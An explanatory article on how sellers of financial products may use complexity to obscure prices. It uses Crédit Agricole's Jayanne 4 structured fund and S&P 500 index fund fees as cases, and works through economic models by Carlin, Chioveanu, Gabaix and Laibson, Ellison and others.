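# Complexity as deliberate obfuscation by sellers of financial products

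## Why a seller might want a product to be hard to compare

In economics, obfuscation is an action that profits a seller because it makes price or quality harder for buyers to learn or compare. Financial products are unusually easy to obfuscate. A bank can define an investment's return by almost any formula, and few households can work out what such an investment is worth. Economists still disagree about how much of the complexity in finance is obfuscation and how much buyers would want anyway.

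The French bank Crédit Agricole (2007) offered a fund called Jayanne 4 through its branches until April of that year. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) reproduces its terms. The fund ran for eight years and followed four share indices, one each for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. It credited the saver with 5 per cent for each of the first three years, and another 5 per cent for each later year only if the worst of the four indices stood at or above its starting level. Separately, the bank recorded the gain on the whole basket every six months, averaged all the readings, and capped the result at 100 per cent. At the end the saver got the original capital back, plus the larger of the total yearly credits and the averaged basket gain.

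Savers put in more than 2 billion euros. In 2015 they received 116 euros for every 100, or 1.8 per cent a year.

Three credits of 5 per cent were certain, so the worst possible payment was 115, and savers received 116, one point more. All eight credits would have paid 140, or about 4.3 per cent a year. The averaging clause matters a good deal, though it looks harmless. If a basket climbs steadily to a 60 per cent gain over eight years, its average reading is a gain of only about 32 per cent.

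Jayanne 4 is hard to compare even with its own predecessor. According to the trade article *Best in France*, the first Jayanne fund used the same four indices, also over eight years. It paid 110 per cent of the basket's average gain, where Jayanne 4 paid 100, but fixed the 5 per cent for two years rather than three. Which fund was the better buy depends on how much the indices swing and how likely they are to fall together, and nobody can read that off a brochure. Why would a bank sell such a product to households, and why in this form?

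Jayanne 4 is a structured retail product, a household investment whose return follows a preset formula based on an underlying asset such as a share index. Investment banks typically build these products out of derivatives, and high-street banks sell them. Savers mostly hold them to the end because leaving early carries heavy penalties. By Célérier and Vallée's count, European institutions have sold more than 2 trillion euros of them since the late 1990s. In France, sales to non-professional clients rose from about 23 billion euros in 2021 to nearly 42 billion in 2023, according to ACPR-AMF's *Cartographie des produits structurés* (2025), a survey by the French banking and markets regulators.

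A mortgage-backed security is a bond paid from a pool of home or commercial loans. The issuer usually divides it into tranches, classes of securities that differ in the order in which they receive payments and absorb losses. Most buyers are professional investors, so these bonds are a harder test for any theory that depends on buyers being confused households.

### The competitive benchmark

In the simplest market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost each of them 100 per unit to supply, and buyers compare the two prices and take the lower. If one seller asks 120, the other wins every customer at 119. The first replies with 118, and so on until both charge 100 and neither makes a profit. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett 2024), a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, uses this market as its standard of comparison. When both prices equal cost, neither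 seller can gain by changing its price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. (If prices come in whole units, the equilibrium can also be one or two units above cost.) Two sellers are enough to produce this result, even if they break the price into sixteen parts, provided that buyers add the parts up.

The result depends on buyers finding the lower price. Buyers learn almost nothing from the visible price of a structured product, because a saver pays 100 euros at every bank and the real price depends on the terms. The useful measure is the markup, the difference between what the buyer pays and what the product costs the seller to provide. For structured products, Célérier and Vallée calculate it as the issue price minus an estimate of fair value, which is what the bank would have to spend on the day of issue to hedge its promise.

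Suppose one bank's product is worth 96 and a rival's is worth 98, and both sell for 100. In the benchmark market the rival would win every customer, but in practice it wins only those who can tell that its product is worth more. A bank that makes the two products harder to compare therefore faces less pressure to lower its markup. The economist Bruce Carlin built a formal model on this idea in 2009.

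### Why sceptical buyers should defeat it

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a good argument that obfuscation should not work. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a box, from zero to 100, and may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement, the seller does best to state the true number. Sellers of good boxes disclose first, sellers of middling boxes must follow or be taken for sellers of bad ones, and eventually only sellers of empty boxes stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

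Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a short proof that a salesman hides nothing that matters from a buyer who understands his motives. Let *v* be the expected quality of the product given everything the salesman knows, and *b* the quality the buyer expects after hearing the salesman's report. The salesman can always report everything, which would bring *b* to *v*, so he never chooses a report that leaves *b* below *v*. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so across all cases the average of *b* equals the average of *v*. Since *b* is never below *v* and the two have the same average, they must be equal every time.

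Grossman proves that even a monopolist cannot mislead customers who have never bought from him before and never will again. He chose this case because it is the most favourable to concealment, and the proof does not rely on competition.

The argument requires that the seller have the information and that buyers know he has it. Statements must also be easy to make and to check afterwards. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who would have to put a patient through something like four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many. Full disclosure then fails, and in the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports only the most favourable facts. The buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one he heard, so limited attention by itself leaves him less informed but does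 not deceive him.

Deception is profitable only if buyers are not suspicious. The unravelling argument depends on the assumption that buyers treat whatever they cannot see or follow as bad news.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the simplest version of the disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was in line with how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback. Buyers of a product like Jayanne 4 get little feedback, because a saver who buys an eight-year fund learns how it did only once, eight years later. Célérier and Vallée suggest that this delay may be why concern for their reputation has not restrained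 the banks.

Jayanne 4 also differs from the box of apples because the bank published the whole formula but not the fair value, the figure savers needed to compare the product with others. Célérier and Vallée describe the markup in these products as undisclosed. A household that reasoned like Grossman's buyers would take a formula it could not price as a sign of a large markup, and would keep its money on deposit until some bank stated a fair value and vouched for it. Any bank with a small markup would then gladly do so. But households bought the products anyway. Grossman's reasoning may fail here partly because fair value comes from a pricing model, so no third party can verify it as easily as counting the apples in a box.

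### Useful complexity

The rival explanation is that the complexity was useful, meaning that buyers would want it even if they understood it fully, for example because it shares risk better or fits the product to a particular need. This is the traditional view of financial innovation and Crédit Agricole's own account of Jayanne 4. The bank aimed the fund at people who wanted to be in the stock market while limiting the risk to their capital, and to get the tax breaks that come with French life insurance. The timing fits this account. According to *Best in France*, a change in the law in July 2005 had let savers move old life-insurance contracts into new ones with a choice of investments without losing those tax breaks, and cautious savers were looking for some exposure to shares. A household would also find it hard to assemble an eight-year guarantee on four indices by itself.

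Decent evidence suggests that guarantees of this kind can help. In *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?*, Célérier, Sodini and Vallée (2023) studied the arrival of capital-guaranteed products in Sweden between 2002 and 2007. Households took them up quickly and widely, and the expected return on their financial portfolios rose with adoption, most of all among households that had shown little willingness to take risks. Célérier and Vallée also argue that European banks used complexity to cater to households in search of yield. The two findings are compatible, because a cautious saver can pay too much for a guaranteed product and still do better than by keeping everything in cash.

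So one product can contain both kinds of complexity, and it makes sense to consider its clauses separately. Unigarant, a German product of 2002, promised to return the capital plus half of any rise in one European index, and its terms fit in two sentences. If cautious savers need a guarantee with some exposure to shares, a product that simple can provide it. The tax break doesn't explain the extra clauses in Jayanne 4 either, since it came from the insurance contract around the fund and would presumably have applied to a plainer fund too. In the bank's defence, averaging, caps and worst-index conditions all make the promise cheaper to hedge, and a bank can pass the saving on to the customer as a larger share of the gain. Finding out whether it did so requires knowing the markup, which can't be worked out from the formula alone.

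A product's complexity does not by itself prove that the seller is hiding poor quality. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who chooses both how good a product is and how hard it is to evaluate. The buyer is rational but can never learn the quality for certain. If she is inclined to accept, even the designer of a good product prefers to make it complex, because a closer look might mislead her into refusing. If she is inclined to refuse, even the designer of a bad product makes it simple, hoping that she will mistake it for a good one. In the model, products become both more complex and better when the designer's interests move closer to the buyer's, but more complex and worse when demand rises or competition weakens. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that strong demand for safe-looking assets, together with growing trust in financial advisers,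 could have produced the worse and more complex products that Célérier and Vallée found, even if no buyer was naive.

### What would count as evidence

Three questions can be put to any suspected case.

1. Did the complexity raise the seller's markup?
2. Did buyers fail to allow for it?
3. Can useful complexity explain the same facts?

Answering the question about markup requires an estimate of what the product cost to provide and a comparison in which little else changes, which is difficult outside a laboratory. Beckett points out that a product with more fees usually also has more features, and that people do not choose products at random, so a difference in outcomes may come from the product or from the sort of person who buys it.

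Even a perfectly estimated high markup would not show that buyers failed to allow for complexity, because a buyer may know that she is paying extra and think the guarantee worth it. Evidence of that failure could come from people choosing an offer that is worse than another in every respect, or paying more for a harder formula that gives them nothing in return. Complicated products would also exist and sell well if their complexity were useful, so the evidence has to be something that usefulness alone would not explain.

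"Deliberate" can mean that a document or a witness proves somebody at the bank added a clause to confuse customers. Such proof is rare. Authorities have fined several banks, including BNP Paribas and the Caisses d'Epargne in France, for misleading investors in the sale of particular structured products. These fines come closer to such proof, although a misleading sales pitch is a separate fault from a confusing formula.

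"Deliberate" can also mean only that the seller kept a design because it was profitable, even if nobody wanted to confuse customers. The first Jayanne fund raised 545 million euros. It was popular, so the bank launched Jayanne 2 a few months later, and Jayanne 4 eventually raised more than three times as much as the original. A bank that repeats what sells and drops what does not will end up with confusing products if confusion makes them profitable. The same process will leave it with guaranteed products if customers value guarantees.

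Data on prices and sales can show at most selection of this kind, not intent. Célérier and Vallée are careful to describe their results only as "consistent with banks strategically using product complexity". The difference hardly matters to the saver, who pays the same markup either way, but it matters more to a court, or to a regulator who hopes to stop the practice by punishing bad intentions.

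## Carlin's model of price complexity

S&P 500 index funds charge widely different fees, even though the competitive benchmark ought to hold for them if it holds anywhere in household finance. They track the same index of large American companies, hold the same shares and earn almost the same return before fees. They also have to publish their fees, which are therefore far easier to find than the markup on Jayanne 4. In 2019 Schwab's fund charged 0.02 per cent and Deutsche's as much as 5.06 per cent, according to *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020), although the two funds earned 31.46 and 31.47 per cent before fees.

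The 5.06 per cent applies to a saver who bought Deutsche's most expensive share class, paid the sales charges and sold after a year. The cheapest class open to everyone cost 2.32 per cent over the same year. Without the sales charges it cost 0.59 per cent, which is still about thirty times what Schwab charged.

Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, explains how such a gap can last when the goods are identical and many firms compete. In his model, each firm chooses both its price and how complex to make that price, and complexity stops some buyers from finding the cheapest firm.

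### Varian's informed and confused buyers

Carlin built on a model that the economist Hal Varian published in 1980, which does not include complexity. In Varian's model, informed buyers know every price and take the lowest, while confused buyers choose a firm at random. The share of confused buyers in the market is fixed. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019) sets out both models in the same notation.

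Suppose two firms can supply a good at zero cost to 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit, and 20 of the buyers are confused. Each firm gets ten confused buyers whatever it charges, so it can always earn 1,000 by charging 100. The cheaper firm also gets the 80 informed buyers, so it sells to 90. It earns 1,000 at a price of about 11, and below that price it would do better to go back to 100. But once one firm charges 100, the other can charge 99 and take all the informed buyers, and the undercutting starts again.

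So no pair of fixed prices is stable. In equilibrium, each firm draws its price at random from the range between 11 and 100, with probabilities such that every price in the range earns 1,000 on average. Together the firms collect 2,000 from 100 buyers, an average price of 20. Identical goods sell at different prices only because some buyers don't compare prices while others do.

### When confusion pays

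In Carlin's model, *n* firms can influence how many buyers are confused. Each firm chooses its price and level of complexity at the same time, without seeing the others' choices. When one firm adds complexity, some informed buyers become confused about every price in the market, including the prices of simple firms. As deHaan and colleagues summarise Carlin, firms can add complexity by writing disclosures badly or by splitting a fund into classes and fees that are hard to add up.

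Suppose a firm makes its price more complex and thereby confuses *d* more buyers. Before, it sold to all *d* of them if it had the lowest price and to none of them otherwise. Now it sells to one *n*th of them whatever its price. The expected change in its sales is therefore

*d* × (1/*n* − the firm's chance of being cheapest).

This is positive only if the firm's chance of being cheapest is below 1/*n*. A firm with a high price is unlikely to win the informed buyers, so it gains by confusing them. A firm with a low price will probably win them, so it wants them to stay informed. Because the gain or loss grows in proportion to *d*, firms use only the highest or the lowest level of complexity.

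The probability of complexity follows from this condition. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that a given rival charges less than *p*. A firm that charges *p* is cheapest if all *n* − 1 rivals charge more, which happens with probability (1 − *F*(*p*))^(*n* − 1). At the cutoff price, where a firm is indifferent between simple and complex, this equals 1/*n*. Taking the (*n* − 1)th root gives

1 − *F*(cutoff) = *n*^(−1/(*n* − 1)).

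The left-hand side is the probability that a firm's price is above the cutoff, in which case the firm chooses high complexity. The probability of high complexity is therefore 0.50 with two firms, 0.67 with five and 0.77 with ten. Chioveanu proves the same formula for a version in which firms can choose only two levels of complexity.

The derivation assumes that *d* does not depend on what rivals do. If it does, multiplying *d* by the chance of being cheapest is invalid, because a firm is most likely to be cheapest when its rivals' prices are high, which is also when those prices are complex.

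### A worked example

In an illustrative case with the same two firms and 100 buyers, 20 buyers are confused when neither firm uses complex pricing, 40 when one does, and 60 when both do. If a regulator bans complexity, the market becomes Varian's market with 20 confused buyers and an average price of 20.

Without the ban, two simple firms would not both stay simple, because a firm charging 100 could sell to 20 confused buyers instead of 10 by becoming complex. Two complex firms would not both stay complex either. With 60 buyers confused, each firm could earn 3,000 by charging 100, so the lowest price it would consider is about 43, where it sells to 70 buyers. By becoming simple at that price, it would sell to 80. Each firm therefore randomizes between simple and complex pricing, and under the formula it chooses complex pricing with probability one half.

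A complex firm that charges 100, the highest price in the range, sells only to its half of the confused buyers. There are 40 confused buyers when its rival is simple and 60 when its rival is complex, or 50 on average, so the firm sells to an average of 25 and earns 2,500. A firm randomises only among prices that earn the same profit, so it also earns 2,500 at every other price in the range. Together the two firms earn 5,000 from 100 buyers, so the average price paid is 50, compared with 20 under the ban.

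A firm charging the cutoff price is always cheaper than a complex rival and more expensive than a simple one. If the firm is simple, it sells to 80 buyers against a complex rival (60 informed and half of the 40 confused) and to ten against a simple one, an average of 45. To earn 2,500 it must charge about 56. The same calculation gives a lowest price of about 29. Simple offers therefore cost between 29 and 56, and complex ones between 56 and 100. The duopoly formulas in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers* (Edwards, 2018) give the same figures when confused buyers choose purely at random.

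Even informed buyers, who can read any fee table, pay more than twice as much as they would in a simple market, because firms have less reason to cut prices when fewer buyers will notice. Given the price distributions, an informed buyer pays about 43 on average, compared with about 18 under the ban. A confused buyer pays about 61, compared with about 27.

### Expensive index funds

In Carlin's model, more expensive offers should also be more complex, and deHaan and colleagues tested this using data on 38 S&P 500 index funds from 1994 to 2017. They compared funds within the same year and spread any one-off sales charge over seven years. They measured how hard a prospectus was to read by its length, sentence length, repetition and the number of funds it covered. They measured fee complexity by counting share classes and the types and tiers of charges.

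Funds with higher fees scored higher on both kinds of complexity. Schwab's fund had one share class and one annual fee, and it described its objective in 14 words. Deutsche's fund, which tracked the same index, had five share classes and used 60 words to describe its objective. Holding the more expensive funds cost households an extra $358 million in 2017.

Deutsche's fee tables may be complex because it serves several kinds of customer and has more to explain, although earlier research found little evidence that clients benefit from multiple classes or fees. This doesn't account for the rest of the complexity. deHaan and colleagues still found a link between fees and hard-to-read text when they looked only at how funds described their objective and the risks of owning shares, which are practically the same for every S&P 500 fund.

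It would be a mistake to conclude that complexity caused the high fees.

In the model, a firm chooses price and complexity together, but the data can show only that the two are correlated. The expensive funds also did more marketing, which in this industry often means paying advisers to recommend a fund, so some of their customers may have followed an adviser's recommendation and ignored the prospectus. The pattern is also not proof of intent, since deHaan and colleagues accept that funds may have arrived at it by trial and imitation.

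### More firms, more complexity

The probability of complexity rises with the number of firms, even though one might expect competition to make prices clearer. A firm whose price is exactly in the middle of the distribution shows why. With one rival, its chance of being cheapest is one half, which equals its 1/*n* share of confused buyers, so it is indifferent to whether buyers are confused. With four rivals, the chance that all four charge more is one in sixteen, while confused buyers, who choose at random, would still give it one sale in five. The firm now prefers confusion, so the cutoff above which firms choose complexity moves down the price distribution.

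The effect of entry on prices is less clear. Carlin claims only that prices may rise as more firms enter. By the same reasoning as in the worked example, the average price paid equals 100 times the share of buyers that a complex firm expects to be confused. Suppose that, however many firms there are, no buyers are confused when all firms are simple and 40 per cent are confused when all are complex. The average price then falls from 30 with two firms to 28.7 with three, but is back to about 30 with six, reaches 31.9 with ten and approaches 40 as the number of firms grows without limit.

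All this assumes that the maximum share of confused buyers stays at 40 per cent. According to Chioveanu, Carlin gives one example in which that maximum is fixed and another in which it falls as firms enter. If it falls far enough, entry can eliminate the confusion even though nearly every firm's prices are complex. But a longer list of funds seems at least as likely to confuse more people.

### When one firm's jargon affects another's

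Chioveanu drops the assumption that a firm's effect on confusion is independent of its rivals. In her model, each additional complex firm confuses β times as many new buyers as the one before it. Carlin's model is the case where β = 1. If β is below 1, the first complex firm confuses the most buyers, perhaps because reading one fee table makes the next one easier. If β is above 1, each complex firm confuses more new buyers than the last, as when people who could cope with one bad prospectus give up after several.

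The table applies the model's formulas to a good that buyers value at 100. As before, no buyers are confused when all firms choose low complexity, and 40 per cent are confused when all choose high complexity. Each cell gives the average price paid, followed by the probability that a firm chooses high complexity.

| Firms | β = 1/2 | β = 1 (Carlin) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.6; 0.67 | 30.0; 0.50 | 22.2; 0.33 |
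| 3 | 36.5; 0.73 | 28.7; 0.58 | 16.9; 0.41 |
| 4 | 37.7; 0.77 | 28.9; 0.63 | 13.9; 0.46 |
| 10 | 39.9; 0.87 | 31.9; 0.77 | 6.4; 0.63 |

Entry makes firms more complex in all three columns, but in the last one it also lowers prices sharply. With β = 2 and many firms, each firm that stays simple roughly halves the number of confused buyers. Three simple firms out of twenty would cut the confused share from 40 per cent to about 5 per cent. A low-price firm therefore gains a lot by being simple, and a few such firms are enough to keep the market competitive.

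Somewhat perversely, buyers do worst in the market where they learn from practice, because the first complex firm there has already confused most of the people who can be confused, and a rival that stays simple barely reduces their number. Counting complex offers is also a poor way to judge a market. With ten firms, the probability of complexity is fairly high in every column, while the average price ranges from 6 to 40.

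Counting complex offers would be just as misleading after a campaign to educate buyers. In the worked example, suppose lessons in financial literacy halve the number of confused buyers in every case, to 10, 20 and 30. The average price falls from 50 to 25, but each firm is still complex half the time, because the lessons reduce the gain and the loss from complexity by the same proportion. Chioveanu proves that this holds generally in her model. She suggests estimating β from data on how complex a market is and how many of its customers make poor choices. This would be well worth doing, because the case for encouraging new firms depends on the value of β.

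### A firm that buyers already know

Confused buyers may not split evenly between firms. Someone who can't compare mortgages may go to the bank where she has her current account. Chioveanu (2019), in *Prominence, complexity, and pricing*, assumes that one of two firms gets more than half of the confused buyers. A firm then profits from complexity if its chance of being cheapest is below its own share of these buyers. The better-known firm has the larger share, so it chooses complexity more often.

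In her numerical example, no buyers are confused when both firms use simple pricing, 40 per cent are confused when one firm uses complex pricing, and 80 per cent are confused when both do. If the known firm attracts 60 per cent of the confused buyers, it chooses complex pricing with probability 0.64 and its rival does so with probability 0.33. The average price is about 60 on the same scale of 100, almost the same as with two equal firms.

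If the known firm attracts 80 per cent of the confused buyers, the rival gets so few that it always keeps its pricing simple. The average price drops to about 55, since the two firms can no longer both have complex pricing. So a famous incumbent facing a little-known entrant can be better for buyers than two equally well-known firms. But the average price is lowest when the known firm attracts about three quarters of the confused buyers, and rises beyond that.

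The results depend on whether firms choose complexity before prices or at the same time. Chioveanu compares her results with a 2014 model by Yiquan Gu and Tobias Wenzel, in which firms commit to a level of complexity before they set prices. In that model, the better-known firm always chooses the highest complexity, and buyers do steadily worse as it becomes better known. Policies that reduce confusion can backfire because the lesser-known firm may respond by choosing more complexity. This order fits a firm that designs a product and reprices it for years. A bank that issues a structured product sets the formula and the markup together, which is closer to Carlin's version.

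### Buyers who never learn and complexity that costs nothing

Firms in Carlin's model pay nothing to add complexity. In the worked example, a firm in an otherwise simple market gains at most 1,000 by becoming complex, equal to its whole profit in that market. Complexity would have to cost more than that to keep both firms simple. Extra pages in a prospectus surely cost less, and an extra clause in a structured product may even save the bank money on hedging.

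The model also assumes that buyers refuse any price above 100, because even a confused customer sees the total when she pays. That is reasonable for a phone contract, but when the markup is hidden, a buyer could pay more than the product is worth to her.

Buyers in the model purchase once and learn nothing afterwards. deHaan and colleagues defend this assumption for mutual funds by citing earlier research in which investors failed to learn from their funds' performance. Carlin and Manso instead model investors who do learn, and find that education meant to speed up their learning may lead producers to obfuscate more and leave everyone worse off overall.

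The hardest assumption to accept is that confused buyers choose at random. In the worked example every simple offer is cheaper than every complex one, so a buyer who cannot work out either price would still do well to pick the shorter fee table, as Grossman's sceptical buyer would. By the formula in Edwards, complexity would disappear from the example if at least half of the confused buyers did this. Chioveanu offers the best defence, that people with little time hear that the whole market is complicated and give up before they look at any particular offer, so they never find out which firms have simple ones. That is believable of a saver who takes whatever her bank suggests, but much less so of one who has two brochures in front of her.

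Real buyers choose poorly, but they don't seem to choose at random. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) asked people to divide $10,000 among four S&P 500 index funds and paid them according to their portfolios' later returns. Most failed to minimise fees, even when they didn't have to look the fees up. They gave a lot of weight to each fund's annual return since it began, which depends largely on the starting date. The people who picked expensive funds sensed that they were making a mistake.

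Some buyers, then, would overpay even in a market with no complexity, like the 20 in the worked example who are confused from the start. Carlin's argument requires that complexity increases the number of such buyers and that high-priced firms are the ones that add complexity. In the laboratory experiment *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, high-priced sellers chose complexity more often when simulated buyers followed Carlin's rule, but the evidence was weaker with human buyers.

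## Other models: hidden fees, wasted time and obscured quality

In Carlin's model, buyers either know every price or choose at random. Few real people do either, and sellers can keep prices high in other ways than by making them hard to read. In several other models, some or all buyers are perfectly rational, which makes it more puzzling that no competitor wins them over by being clear.

### Fees left out of the advertised price

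Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, study shrouding, the practice of hiding part of the price, such as the cost of a printer's ink, from the buyer at the time of purchase. A rational buyer who cannot see the price of the ink assumes that it is high, much as Grossman's buyer assumes the worst about the apples. If everyone reasoned like this, firms would gain nothing by hiding the price, so Gabaix and Laibson add to their model some buyers who don't think about the ink at all.

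A hypothetical example of bank accounts shows why a rival may gain nothing by exposing a hidden fee. An account costs a bank 100 a year to run. Half the customers ignore overdraft fees and end up paying 60 a year, all of it profit for the bank. The other half know about the fees and avoid them by watching their balance, a chore they would pay 20 to be rid of. Banks compete on the advertised price until they make no profit, which brings that price down to 70. The bank then loses 30 on each account before overdraft fees, and the fees cover this loss because they average 30 per account. Inattentive customers pay 130 including the fees, while attentive customers pay 70 and do a chore equivalent to another 20, for a total of 90.

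Now a rival offers an account for 100 with no fees, and advertises what overdrafts cost elsewhere. An inattentive customer who sees the advertisement learns that she has been paying 130, and that she could pay 90 by staying with her bank and watching her balance. The rival has cost its competitor 60 a year without gaining a customer, and it can't match 90 without making a loss. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". This happens even if advertising is free, because customers who learn about the fees stay with their bank and avoid them.

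The curse requires a large enough subsidy. In the example, attentive customers pay 30 less than their account costs to provide, and avoiding the fee costs them only 20. If a quarter of customers were inattentive instead of half, the advertised price would be 85. An attentive customer's total cost would then be 105, including the 20 for avoiding the fee, and she would choose the honest account.

The banks in this example earn nothing from shrouding the fees, because competition leads them to pass the fee revenue on through a lower advertised price. Inattentive customers subsidise attentive ones, who therefore have no reason to complain, even though they waste effort avoiding a service that costs the bank nothing to provide.

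Hidden prices can also raise profits, even if every buyer knows the extras exist. Edwards (2017), in *Essays in Industrial Organisation*, describes a 2005 model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which firms advertise a basic product and buyers learn the price of the upgrade only when they visit. Richer customers care less about small price differences and are more likely to upgrade. Suppose a firm sells the basic product for 10 less than it costs and makes 40 on an upgrade that half its customers take, for an average profit of 10 per customer. Cutting the basic price would attract mostly bargain hunters. If only one in ten of them upgrades, the firm earns an average of 4 from upgrades on each new customer but loses more than 10 on the basic product, so firms don't cut the basic price.

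The curse of debiasing protects only fees that an alert customer can avoid, such as the penalty for leaving a structured product early. A saver who plans to stay to the end never pays it. But the markup on Jayanne 4 was built into the formula, so every buyer paid it. A bank that exposed a rival's markup would give savers a good reason to leave, so this model doesn't explain why such markups stay hidden.

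### Using up the buyer's time

*A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) assumes that all buyers are rational and overlook nothing. The firms sell identical goods, and a buyer must spend time at each firm to learn its price. Economists call this time, plus any money or effort involved, her search cost. Each firm can secretly make its price slower to find, for instance with a confusing website or a long sales interview.

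Delay can help the firm by making a buyer less willing to visit another one. A rational buyer ignores time she has already lost, but each extra half hour of shopping may be more of a burden than the last, because she is getting tired or late for something else. Suppose avoiding the first half hour is worth 2 to her, the second 4 and the third 8, and she expects to save 5 by spending half an hour at a second firm. If the first firm gives her a price within half an hour, she goes on to the second, because 5 is more than 4. If it keeps her for an hour, she buys, because avoiding another half hour is worth 8. Ellison and Wolitzky show that market prices can change dramatically even if the burden of each further minute increases only slightly.

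Their second mechanism works even if each extra minute of searching is no more burdensome than the last, provided that buyers do not know how long it takes to find a price in this market. Suppose buyers believe that every firm adds ten minutes of needless delay. If a visit takes 40 minutes, they infer that the real work takes 30 and that the next visit will also take 40. If one firm drops its delay, its visitors finish in 30 minutes. They infer that the real work takes 20 and that the next visit will take only 30, so more of them go on to check other firms' prices, and the firm loses customers to its rivals. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep the delay, even though it does not mislead buyers on average.

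Buyers don't know in advance how long a visit will take, so a quick firm attracts no extra visitors to make up for those who leave. If delay costs firms nothing, some obfuscation must therefore occur, unless search costs are already so high that buyers would accept even the highest price. Ellison and Wolitzky also find that when buyers' search costs fall, firms obfuscate more, which offsets at least part of the benefit.

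That prediction bears directly on price-comparison websites. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied internet retailers of computer parts that relied on a price search engine, Pricewatch, for customers. Easy comparison made demand for some products extremely sensitive to price, and the retailers responded with obfuscation. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, recount one of the cruder methods. Pricewatch did not at first collect shipping costs, so some firms listed a memory module at $1 and revealed a $40 charge for "shipping and handling" at checkout.

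The shipping fee trick is closer to shrouding than to delay, and real sellers have no reason to use only one method. Ellison and Ellison found evidence that obfuscation raised profits both by leaving buyers less informed and by making price cuts attract unprofitable customers, as in the 2005 model.

Ellison and Wolitzky's search model fits structured products less well than memory modules. In the model, a buyer who puts in the time learns the price. But a saver who listens to an hour's explanation of Jayanne 4 still doesn't know the markup, though she may well be too tired to visit another bank.

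### Changing the product once customers understand it

In *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, Carlin and Manso (2010) assume that people who buy the same kind of product for years eventually learn which offers are good, and that a provider can make them start again. They describe a company with two money funds, one cheaper than the other. Experts always hold the cheap fund, while other investors choose at random until they learn which is cheaper, so fewer of them pay the higher fee over time. The company then opens a third fund with low fees and gradually raises the fees of the old cheap one. The experts move to the new fund, and the others have to learn again which fund is cheapest.

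The provider earns more from uninformed investors than from informed ones, but pays a fixed cost each time it changes its funds. When investors learn by reading, the uninformed share after time *t* is

(1 − *x*) × e^(−λ*t*),

where *x* is the share of experts and λ is the speed of learning. In Carlin and Manso's numerical example half the investors are experts. The provider earns 10 from each informed investor and 15 from each uninformed one in every period, a change of funds costs 1, and the interest rate is 3 per cent.

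If a period is a year, their condition implies that the most profitable interval between fund changes first shortens and then lengthens as non-experts learn faster. The provider changes its funds every 3.2 years if non-experts need ten years on average to find the best fund, every 1.4 years if they need one year, and every 1.5 years if they need six months. If they need less than about five months, it leaves its funds alone. The provider has little learning to undo when non-experts learn slowly, and a new fund confuses them too briefly to justify its cost when they learn very fast.

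This is why Carlin and Manso warn that a small education programme can backfire. But their basic model counts only the cost of changing the funds as a loss, because a higher fee just moves money from investors to the provider. In the same example, faster learning (one year instead of ten) reduces the average share of uninformed investors from about 43 to 27 per cent, so investors as a group pay less, although the funds change more than twice as often. The argument against small programmes is stronger once the model includes other losses, such as the effort of becoming an expert and the savers who give up and stay out of the market.

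The effect of training more experts depends on how investors learn. If they learn by reading, more experts always reduce obfuscation, but if they learn from one another, a few more experts can increase it. Without experts, investors have nobody to learn from, so a provider has no learning to undo. Adding a few experts lets learning begin, which gives the provider a reason to obfuscate.

In this model, competition leads providers to change their funds less often, because each change has a fixed cost and a provider with a smaller share of the market has fewer uninformed customers from whom to recover it. In Carlin's earlier model, where complexity is free, competition has the opposite effect. Carlin and Manso also predict that providers change widely held funds more often than specialised ones, and that products change more often where prices for similar funds differ more. They knew of no test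 of the second prediction.

### Competing for attention

*The Tragedy of Complexity* (Oehmke and Zawadowski, 2019, preliminary draft) starts from complexity that buyers want. Extra features and customised terms make a product more valuable, but a contract that is twice as complex takes twice as long to understand equally well. A buyer divides a fixed amount of time among everything she buys. Each seller keeps a fixed share of the value of his own product, so he profits when she studies it more closely and gets more out of it, but he ignores the time this takes from her other products. An insurer that customises its health policy, for example, leaves its customers less time to understand their pensions.

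In Oehmke and Zawadowski's model, buyers spend the most time on moderately complex products, because very simple ones need little study and hopelessly complicated ones don't repay it. To attract attention, sellers therefore make simple products too complex and complex products too simple. Oehmke and Zawadowski count current accounts, with their many contingent fees and promotional interest rates, among the simple products made too complex. They also give a test for a harmful change, which they call the software update effect. If an update makes a product worse for someone who spends no more time on it than before, the seller probably added too much complexity.

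More time or better tools can then produce excess complexity. In the draft's example with two identical products, the ideal complexity would be 1 if the buyer had unlimited time. With a time budget of 1, solving the equations gives a market complexity of about 0.86, slightly below the best level of 0.88. With a budget of 4, the market's complexity is 0.91, slightly above the best level of 0.89. A buyer with more time understands each product well, and sellers attract more attention to well-understood products by complicating them. The excess is small, though, and vanishes as the buyer's time becomes unlimited.

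These sellers gain when buyers understand the product better, so none of this is obfuscation. The model also fits Jayanne 4 poorly, because it implies that the fund was too simple if savers barely understood it, and about as complex as it should have been if they had given up trying to.

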